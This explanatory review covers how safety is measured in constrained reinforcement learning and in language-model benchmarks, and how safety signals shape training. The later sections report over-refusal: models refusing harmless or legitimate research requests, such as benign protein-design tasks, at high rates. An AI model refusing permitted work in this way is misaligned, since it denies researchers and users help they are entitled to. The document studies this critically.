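Milosevic and colleagues checked this form on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using agents trained without constraints. With their discount factor, the fitted curve should start at a height of 100. It started at 77 for the ant-shaped robot and 81 for the half-cheetah, which they consider close enough. It started at 21 for the button-pressing task with a car, which they call the clearest case where additive cost is still needed. They call the goal task inconclusive because the agent rarely violated the constraint. The hopper's curve started at 62.5, which they mark as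 a match in their table but describe as a mismatch in their text.

The training results fit this pattern only partly. After a million steps, both survival-based methods had costs below 2 with the ant and the half-cheetah, but above 300 in the button-pressing task, where the limit was 25. No method met that limit. The methods designed for additive cost came closer, at 32 to 62, but earned almost no reward. In a circling task that also failed to match the required curve, a survival-based method earned the most reward of any method within the limit. A mismatch is therefore a reason not to treat the survival score as a measure of total cost, but it does not mean that training will fail.

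### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

All the measures so far compare an outcome with a fixed line. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with what would have happened to the same person under a different action. If Y(a) is a patient's outcome under treatment a, and a′ is a reference treatment, then a harms the patient when Y(a) is lower than Y(a′). They define two measures for patients in a given state:

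harm rate = P(Y(a) < Y(a′))

harm value = E[max(0, Y(a′) − Y(a))]

In one example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

The main method subtracts the harm rate from the outcome, multiplied by a trade-off parameter β:

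utility = Y(a) − β × harm rate

The harm rate is a yes-or-no measure, so a slightly longer recovery counts the same as a death. Only the harm value reflects severity. If cost is treated as a bad outcome, the harm rate is 2.5% for replacing the steady policy with the erratic one and 97.5% for the reverse, so the policy with the rare disasters scores better. The harm value is about 24.4 in both directions, so the two policies score equally, as they did on average cost.

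The comparison also depends on the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments. Li and colleagues have to assume this correlation, and they acknowledge that it can't be measured from the data, because each patient receives only one treatment at a time. Suppose that surgery is better by 1 point on average, and that outcomes under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. By their formula, surgery harms 36% of patients if the correlation is 0, 13% if it is 0.9 and none if it is 1. They recommend trying a range of correlations.

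In simulations with 1,000 individuals and 20 time steps, the method had the lowest average harm of the four policies compared and the second-highest outcome, behind a policy that ignored harm. Increasing β reduced both harm and outcome. Li and colleagues also used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With a correlation of 0 and β at 3, the harm rate fell from 26.8% to 12.2% and the outcome from 6.06 to 5.32. With β at 7, the harm rate was 6.5% and the outcome was 5.10.

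These results are less robust than they appear. The paper reports a harm rate of 26.8% for the policy that ignores harm at all three correlations tested, although its formula makes that rate depend on the correlation. It seems to vary the assumed correlation when training the new policy but not when measuring harm. The results also depend on the choice of reference, because almost any treatment looks harmless compared with a bad enough alternative.

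### What the extra detail costs

A designer who prefers to limit average cost can object that richer constraints need more data, more modelling and more choices, each of which can go wrong. The data problem is the hardest to avoid. A test of 30 episodes has a 47% chance of containing none of the erratic policy's disasters, and the policy would then get a perfect score on every measure calculated from the recorded costs. Modelling can supply some of the missing information, but only by making assumptions about the shape of the cost distribution, which states are recoverable, or how outcomes that nobody can observe together are correlated.

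The extra settings also affect results in ways that are hard to predict. An average limit needs one number, whereas a chance constraint needs a total and a probability, and the survival method needs a strictness and a required level of survival. Milosevic and colleagues tested fixed values of the strictness, k, in the goal task. At 0.005, the reward was 26.9 and the cost was 45.7, well over the limit of 25. At 0.05, the cost fell to 22.9, but the reward fell to −0.3. At 0.2, the cost rose to 55.9 and the reward was still about zero.

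The reply is weaker when disasters are severe enough to dominate the total harm, because the average then hides them. But a CVaR estimate for the worst 2% of 250 episodes uses only five episodes, so a designer may learn more by reporting the average harm and examining those five individually.

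## How do language model benchmarks decide that an answer is unsafe, and for whom?

A simulator can calculate a robot's cost from its position and speed, but judging a language model's answer requires reading it. Because a benchmark may collect thousands of answers, the judge is usually another language model. The designer's choices about this judge determine what counts as unsafe, as the event threshold and cost limit do in a robot task.

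### From an answer to a verdict

A benchmark starts with a prompt set, a list of requests, and collects the tested model's answer to each one. A judge model then rates each answer against a rubric, on a scale that may be yes or no, 1 to 5, or anything between 0 and 1. The judge, rubric and scale together make up the scorer. A pass mark converts each score into a verdict of safe or unsafe, and the benchmark reports the share of unsafe answers. Developers can also train models on these verdicts, so a scorer's quirks may affect how those models behave as well as the published figure.

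The choice of cutoff alone can change the measured rate of harmful answers severalfold. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, had GPT-4o rate 1,040 answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. When they counted ratings of 3 and above as harmful, the rate was 4.6%. When they counted only 5s, as some published studies do, it was 1.3%. With another judge prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% wherever they put the cutoff, because the ratings clustered at 0 and 10.

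One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 answers by hand and considered 4.6% of them harmful, the same rate as the judge with a cutoff of 3. But the two did not always pick the same answers. Their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Wan and colleagues then compared eight evaluators, including keyword matching, trained classifiers and judge models. All eight classified 928 of the answers the same way, nearly always as "not harmful". They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human labeller considered harmful.

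Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of harm. When a model responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two evaluators flagged the story for violence and two treated it as parody. Keyword matching counts any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. Other disagreements come from plain errors. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 32 answers from Llama 3 that appear to be refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or weapons. The tool rated Llama 3 more than twice as unsafe as Llama 2 (7.7% against 3.5%), although the hand labels showed little difference (5.0% against 4.2%).

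Researchers often adopt an existing definition of harm without stating it. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Five of the papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

### Five benchmarks with their parts exchanged

If two benchmarks rate a model differently, the cause could be the prompts or the scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the two by pairing each of their five benchmarks' prompt sets with all five scorers, giving 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four standard ones, three "abliterated" ones (edited to seldom refuse) and six popular fine-tuned versions, including some for finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers rated that same answer, so random variation in the answers cannot explain why the scorers differ.

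| Scorer | Judge model | Scale | What pushes the score towards unsafe | Average on its own prompts | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Yes or no | Gives some level of answer | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | 0 to 1 | Doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Yes or no | Raises an ethical concern | 0.57 | 0.35 |
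| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | 1 to 5 | Complies with a request that breaks policy | 2.5 out of 5 | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Yes or no | Contains specific harmful details | 0.20 | 0.12 |

In the last column, one scorer rates 97% of the answers unsafe, while another rates about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, and it gave near-maximum rates on the other prompt sets too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their comparisons between models because a scorer that fails nearly every answer cannot distinguish a careful model from a reckless one.

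They also measured how much the unsafe rate varied when they changed one component and kept the other fixed. Changing the scorer produced a median standard deviation of 0.155, and changing the prompts produced 0.099. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. They call this suggestive, which seems right for so few models and a p-value of exactly 0.05. Because they replaced the judge, rubric, scale and pass mark together, the experiment can't show which of them had the largest effect.

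The choice of prompts and scorer matters most to a buyer comparing models in the middle of the safety ranking. One finance model moved across nine places depending on the combination used, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six. Models at the extremes hardly moved. Gemma-2, the safest, stayed between 11th and 13th place (13th being safest), and two of the abliterated models, whose refusals someone had removed, stayed among the four least safe. Buyers hardly need a benchmark to identify an abliterated model. A benchmark would be most useful for comparing ordinary models with similar records, but those comparisons depend most on the scorer.

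The earlier finding that benchmarks disagree about privacy, political campaigning and hate comes from the same experiment. Khan and Hadfield-Menell reasoned that if benchmarks measure privacy harm, one benchmark's privacy ranking of the models should be more like another benchmark's privacy ranking than like its own fraud ranking. The table compares the two correlations.

| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
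|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four categories pass the test, but three pass by less than 0.01, and with 13 models such margins mean very little. The gaps in the last three rows are too large to dismiss in this way. For privacy, a model's rank depends more on which benchmark the tester used than on anything the benchmarks have in common. Scorers disagreed most about borderline answers, such as an explanation of how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantive explanation, while others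 penalise only step-by-step detail.

### The strict line was the steadiest

One finding favours simple thresholds. The JailbreakBench scorer, which applies a strict yes-or-no test for specific harmful details, varied least across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.090 for HEx-PHI, 0.139 for HarmEval and 0.142 for StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT is the only one of the five scorers with a continuous scale, so a finer scale evidently doesn't guarantee a more consistent measurement.

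A steady scorer isn't necessarily a good one. A scorer that passed every answer would be perfectly steady, and the ForbiddenQuestions scorer is steady because it fails nearly every answer. JailbreakBench's low rates leave less room for variation. The yes-or-no format doesn't explain the result, because HarmEval also uses it and varied more than twice as much, while HEx-PHI came second with a five-point scale. Khan and Hadfield-Menell credit strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. Of these, the two steadiest scorers share the explicit rubric.

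### Judges bring their own thresholds

Two judges using the same rubric can apply different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had two models judge the same 3,534 clinical answers. They agreed on 67%, with a kappa of only 0.19. In 1,147 cases the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, called an answer unsafe and Claude Sonnet 5 called it safe, while the reverse happened just 15 times. This one-sided pattern looks much more like a difference in thresholds than random error. The difference also affected the study's main result, since the prompting method reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and 13.1 according to the other.

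Judges differ most where the harm is a matter of policy. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers about regulated fields such as finance as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other five judges did not take this view. Individual judges were also less reliable on these answers. Llama-3.3-70B gave the same safety verdict across six languages about 98% of the time on regulated advice and 97% of the time on violence and similar harms. But a judge that gives nearly every answer the same verdict will often agree with itself by chance. After correction for this, Llama's agreement with itself was 0.51 on regulated advice and 0.79 on violence and similar harms.

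A benchmark's published rubric is weak evidence of the threshold its judge actually applied. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 judges responded to new facts and to changes in safety policy. Giving the judges facts, such as the meaning of slang that had appeared after their training, raised their average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. When the policy was changed, for example to allow sexual content or to prohibit neutral information about a sensitive topic, the judges mostly kept to the threshold they had learned in training.

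### A rubric for every prompt

More specific instructions seem to work better. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiagSafe, a benchmark of 3,489 prompts in English and Chinese, each with its own rubric. A rubric lists an average of 4.5 harmful behaviours that an answer to its prompt might contain. Each behaviour comes with exemptions, such as a refusal or a general discussion of the concept. Eight further questions measure usefulness, so that a model can't get full credit by refusing everything.

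The researchers tested the rubrics by comparing judge models' verdicts with human labels on 236 answers. With a generic safety prompt, the judge model Hy3 matched the human labels 87.29% of the time. Giving it the detailed policy for the relevant type of harm barely changed this (86.86%). With the rubric for the individual prompt, agreement rose to 95.34%, or 19 more answers than with the generic prompt. Hy3 had also written the rubrics, which may have helped it, but two other judges improved too, from 80.51% to 89.41% and from 85.17% to 90.25%. Agreement between pairs of judges also increased, from a kappa of 0.56 to 0.77 with the generic prompt to 0.83 to 0.86 with the rubrics.

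This is consistent with the finding that judges resist a new policy. A DiagSafe rubric lists concrete behaviours for the judge to look for, and the judge would probably have classed most of them as harmful without the rubric.

The rubrics also record differences that a safe-or-unsafe verdict omits. Seven models answered a prompt for a warm, humorous account of inhaling gas from cream canisters. Three gave safe answers: a refusal with an alternative, a bare refusal, and a description that emphasised nerve damage. The four unsafe answers ranged from a pleasant description with too little warning to one that also covered how the gas is produced and where to get it. But DiagSafe's headline figure is the share of answers with at least one harmful behaviour that no exemption covers, so an answer with one such behaviour counts the same as an answer with four.

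That figure can also hide where a model fails. Three models had overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates on radiological and nuclear topics ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Li and colleagues report these breakdowns, although a list of behaviours is not a scale of harm, because it does not specify how much worse one behaviour is than another.

### What two classes leave out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 166 (79%) rely wholly or mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and that only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

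*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, measures both how often models give harmful answers and how severe those answers are. It labels 3,801 pairs of images and requests from 0 (no harm) to 10 (lethal or catastrophic) and tests 17 models. Two of the best had nearly the same rate of harmful answers, 11.31% for Qwen3VL-235B and 11.87% for Claude 4 Sonnet, but the average severity of those answers was 60.60 for Qwen and 47.77 for Claude. Multiplying rate by severity gives Qwen about a fifth more harm per request, even though it gave harmful answers slightly less often.

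The models were also less careful with mild requests. They gave harmful answers to 31% of requests at levels 1 to 3, 23% at levels 4 to 6 and 24% at levels 7 to 10. A single harmful rate combines these groups, so a developer could lower it by fixing only the mild cases. The labels are also less reliable than an eleven-point scale implies. GPT-4o assigned them, and they rate the intent behind a request, so they don't distinguish a vague answer from a detailed one.

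The effect of collapsing severity levels into two classes is clearer when people label both the prompts and the answers. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had annotators rate the severity of 1,250 prompts and the answers from two OpenAI models as safe, low, medium or high. Their totals break down as follows.

| Prompt | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 745 |
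| Harmful | Harmful, but milder than the prompt | 18 |
| Harmful | As severe as the prompt | 83 |
| Harmful | More severe than the prompt | 8 |
| Safe | Safe | 364 |
| Safe | Harmful | 32 |

With yes-or-no labels, the second, third and fourth rows would merge into 109 cases of a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. The 18 cases where the model toned the material down would look the same as the 8 where it made it worse.

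Of the 141 harmful answers, 95 were low in severity, 39 medium and 7 high. The labels do not specify how much worse one level is than another, so the high-severity answers' share of the total harm depends on the weights chosen. If the three levels count as 1, 2 and 3 units of harm, the share is 11%. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, it is 59%. The second set of weights may be more accurate for harms that rise steeply, but it makes most of the estimate depend on seven answers. Yu and colleagues found that only 14 of the 36 benchmarks with severity levels give a principled reason for them, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

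The severity levels measure how explicit an answer is. In one example that Hu and colleagues print, a user mentions an interest in bondage equipment and the model replies with precautions for using it safely. That answer received the highest severity level, while a factual account of how a thumbscrew injured people got a medium rating for violence. Both ratings follow the rubric, but the explicit details in the first answer probably make injury less likely.

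Automatic graders are also less accurate on the finer scale. When GPT-5 rated the prompts, its F1 score was 0.87 for separating harmful from safe, but averaged 0.75 over the four levels. Even with only two classes, human annotators agreed with just 23% of the harmful labels it gave to the models' answers. Nearly half of its errors on answers involved educational or explanatory text.

Reporting a second threshold takes less work than building a full severity scale. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, lists the rate of unsafe answers beside the rate of violations that a user could readily act on. Qwen3.5 had rates of 11.06% and 4.24%, and Kimi-K2.5 had 28.43% and 18.55%. Kimi gave about two and a half times as many unsafe answers as Qwen, but more than four times as many highly actionable ones. For agents, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes a defence that reduced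 the yes-or-no failure rate to zero, while one episode, 2% of the total, still reached level 4 on a severity scale. One episode is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the yes-or-no rate did not show it at all.

Some benchmarks reduce severity scores to a yes-or-no verdict. *MHSafeEval* (2026) has a judge rate mental health conversations from 1 to 5 and counts every score of 2 or higher as a clinically significant failure. *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry group MLCommons, gives each answer a yes-or-no verdict, then uses the share of violations to assign the system one of five grades. A system earns "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its answers are violations. The other grades depend on how its violation rate compares with a reference system's. For example, "Very Good" means no more than half the reference rate. Because the grades depend only on how often a system fails, a system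 can earn "Excellent" even if its few failures are catastrophic.

### The same answer for a different person

The harm from advice depends as much on who follows it as on what it says. A suggestion to fast for a day poses little risk to most healthy adults but a serious risk to someone with an eating disorder. Exposure limits have a similar problem, because some workers react to concentrations that their colleagues tolerate.

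Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much an answer's safety score depends on who the user is. They used real Reddit posts to write questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask. People with professional experience in those fields then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the user.

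A judge model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The ratings reflected the likelihood and severity of harm and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. The first rating assumed a generic user, and the second was based on one of the client profiles. Only the information given to the judge differed between the two ratings.

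| User's vulnerability | Generic user | With profile, health | With profile, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | About 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

These are approximate averages. On this scale 5 is "safe" and 3 is "somewhat unsafe", so with a pass mark of 4 an answer could pass for the generic user but fail for the most vulnerable users. The drop appeared with all three models and in both fields. For users with low vulnerability, the generic score was slightly too low, if anything.

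Because real users might mention their circumstances, the researchers added one, three or five facts to the questions, such as the user's income or debts, and collected new answers. One version began with the facts that professionals considered most relevant, and the other with those that ordinary users thought they would be most likely to mention. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The order made no significant difference, mainly because the two lists shared, on average, 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

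Nobody checked the judge that produced these numbers against experts, which Kempermann and colleagues call a fundamental limitation. This is more of a concern because professionals designed the high-vulnerability profiles to combine several risks, and a judge might lower its score because the person sounds fragile, even if the advice would do them no harm. Three profiles per level for each theme are also too few to represent the public. The direction of the effect is believable, but it is unknown whether the true drop is two points or one.

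In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) later applied the same rubric to real conversations. They obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and identified 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a judge model from another company, scored these conversations with and without a profile of the user. The profile contained only what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, so ChatGPT could in principle have taken it into account.

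Without the profile, between 20.6% and 26.3% of conversations in each country were high-risk (a score of 3 or below). With the profile, this share was 13 to 17 percentage points higher, and about one in four conversations that had seemed safe were rated unsafe for the person concerned. Fitness advice went from one of the safest-looking topics to one of the riskiest. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond invented clients, although the sample came from a crowdsourcing site and the judge was again a model, not a clinician.

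These figures depend partly on two choices the researchers made. They set the cutoff for high risk at 3, which is their own convention, and they gave each conversation the score of its worst message, so a long conversation has more chances to count as high-risk than a short one. Scoring by the worst message suits a harm that a single bad instruction can cause, such as a wrong dose, better than one that builds up gradually.

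Most benchmarks cannot detect such problems. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68% used isolated, single-turn exchanges, in which a user has no history. Only five dealt with a group of well-documented but neglected risks that includes unequal harm to vulnerable people. The reviewers describe their counts as indicative, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if many benchmarks had been miscoded.

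They also point out that benchmarks ignore how often each kind of request occurs. They multiply the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful or toxic requests and 19.4% of violent or extremist ones, a fourfold difference. Requests of the second kind were also more common, at 0.79% of real queries against 0.14%, so by this formula the difference in exposure is about 22-fold. (The paper prints a higher figure for violence, which doesn't match its own formula.)

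Weighting by use measures something different from a safety score, as the review's trial benchmark of American teenagers' conversations about mental health shows. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate answers equally often, 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that difference comes from the number of users, since the estimate assigns ChatGPT 59% of the teenagers and Claude 3%. The weighted figure would be useful to a health authority deciding where to intervene, but a parent choosing between the two models would learn more from the unweighted score, and more still from a score for teenagers like their own.

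## What do language models learn from a safe-or-unsafe training signal?

Developers can use safety verdicts to train a model as well as test it. The usual starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If people give only one overall preference, they have to decide for each pair whether any extra help outweighs any extra harm.

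### A cost model with a line at zero

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and applied the constrained approach from robotics to a language model. Annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separate rankings made them more consistent. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

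The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a separate cost model. For each pair of answers, the cost model tries to minimise

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

Here C₁ is the cost of the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful, C₂ is the cost of the other, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The label s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term orders the answers by harm, and the other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. The cost is therefore graded, but a yes-or-no label sets the event threshold.

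Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead and used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. Limiting the average is more permissive here than in Safety Gym, where costs are never negative, because a very harmless answer can cancel out a harmful one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of zero.

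Three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, cut the share of answers that annotators judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. By the third round, the model was safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness instead of increasing it, as expected, since the multiplier falls once the model meets the limit. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

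In an experiment on the value of grading, they replaced the cost model with the raw score of an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier, and harmlessness improved much less. Their explanation is that the rankings give the model a direction to move in, and the labels determine how much weight safety needs.

### The case for returning to a classifier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that enough comparisons can push a harmless answer's cost above zero, where it counts as harmful. Annotators who compare two harmless answers have to rank one as more harmful, which raises its cost. In the paper's example, five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so the rankings get twice the weight of the labels. If the safer of two harmless answers has a cost of −0.9, the best-fitting cost for the other is about 0.1.

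This result depends on counting each label only once. The formula from Dai and colleagues counts both labels again in every comparison. The ranking and the label then have equal weight for the second answer, and its best cost is −0.45. The ranking still moves that cost closer to zero, where a small error could give it the wrong sign, but does not move it past zero.

The experimental evidence against the cost model is stronger. Pandit and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF. Human experts judged at least 714 of them safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 safe. It assigned a high cost to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because the reply mentioned picking a lock. Dai and colleagues had measured about 86% accuracy on their own test data, so the size of the gap is surprising. Unfamiliar prompts or a mismatch between the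 two scales could explain some of it.

Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, and the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. They changed the cost model and the penalty together, so the comparison does not show that the classifier was responsible. The size of the penalty also mattered, since a fixed weight of 30 kept every answer on the safe side of the limit but made many of them much less helpful.

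The classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures its confidence that an answer is unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. A mild violation can score 0.95 as easily as a disastrous one. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their binary labels do not capture degrees of harm.

Other researchers kept the separate cost and changed the constraint or the training method. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD constrains the distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning.

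### Refusal training and its two errors

Refusal training labels the request as safe or unsafe, rather than the answer as in Safe RLHF. It trains the model to comply fully with safe requests and decline unsafe ones. OpenAI trained its earlier ChatGPT models this way.

A model trained on a safe-or-unsafe signal can refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, or fully answer a harmful request that looks innocent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that asked more bluntly. The information would have been equally dangerous in both cases, but o3's training had focused on the apparent intent of the request.

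Refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, is still common. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 7,664 requests from ten public test sets in August 2026. The models refused few of the harmless requests in the classic over-refusal sets, so these older tests no longer reveal much over-refusal. Refusal depends more on what a request asks for than on its topic. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models no longer refused 263 of them.

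Over-refusal can be much higher in specialist fields. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks in May 2026. Each task had three versions: benign (an ordinary human protein), borderline (a protein from a serious pathogen) and dual-use (a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens). Another 15 requests were plainly harmful. The table gives refusal rates for seven of the models.

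| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

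A high refusal rate is weak evidence of good judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests as Opus 4.5, but it could not refuse more dual-use requests because Opus 4.5 already refused all of them. Weidener and colleagues therefore score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on benign requests from its refusal rate on dual-use requests. Grok 4.20 has the highest score, 0.787.

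That score treats refusal as the right response to dual-use requests, but these requests describe legitimate research. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores only about 0.13, which counts as poor discrimination, even though it refused nearly all the plainly harmful requests and few of the others. A vaccine researcher might reasonably prefer Gemini to Grok. Half of the 18 frontier models often gave hedged, partial answers to dual-use requests, which a yes-or-no refusal rate counts the same as full answers.

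These figures describe the services people use, which may include filters as well as the model. The judges assigned the same reason, safety policy, to 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's four models, which suggests that the refusals come from standard templates more than case-by-case reasoning. Jordan counted blocks by providers' classifiers separately from the models' own refusals, because users can't lift a block by anything they say later in the conversation. Over-refusal by these classifiers may persist even if a developer changes how it trains the model.

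### Rewarding help within the policy

In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues introduced safe-completion training, which judges the answer instead of the request. OpenAI used it for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose between three kinds of response: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer with

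reward = h × s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's wider interests through good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Borderline, low-severity violations score in between.

OpenAI also changed how it separates safe from unsafe answers. Under its earlier policy on illicit behaviour, the model had to refuse any request that sought or closely resembled "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", or whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but may not give usable directions. A user who announces a plan to hurt someone should still get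 a refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

The new policy and the new reward are separate changes. The policy moves the line between safe and unsafe, which allows the model to help more whether or not the reward is graded. The graded reward affects how the model behaves close to that line.

### When a mildly unsafe answer earns the most

Suppose a model can respond to a dual-use request in four ways. The scores below are invented to illustrate how the reward works. The last two columns show what each response's reward would be if any violation reduced it to zero, or if the developer squared the safety score.

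| Answer | h | s | h × s | No reward for any violation | h × s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Partial answer within the policy | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full answer, mildly unsafe | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Full answer, seriously unsafe | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The product gives the model a reason to offer partial help instead of refusing, which is the main purpose of the method. But the mildly unsafe answer gets a higher reward than either safe answer. In this example, a full answer gets a higher reward than the partial one whenever the full answer's safety score is above 0.6. Yuan and colleagues say the method aims to maximise helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but a product rewards a small violation if it adds enough help.

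A yes-or-no safety score would prevent this trade. It would also give the seriously unsafe answer the same reward as the mildly unsafe one, so training would not teach a model to limit the damage when it breaks the policy. Squaring the safety score makes the partial answer score higher in this example, but a slightly safer full answer, with a safety score of 0.8, would still beat it.

A developer could get both effects by keeping the safety score of every violation below 0.3 and grading severity within that range. Even a fully helpful violation would earn less than the refusal, and a mild violation would still earn more than a severe one. This resembles the Dual penalty for agents with a budget. The approach only works if the judge can reliably identify violations, because a harmless answer misjudged as a violation would lose at least 70% of its reward.

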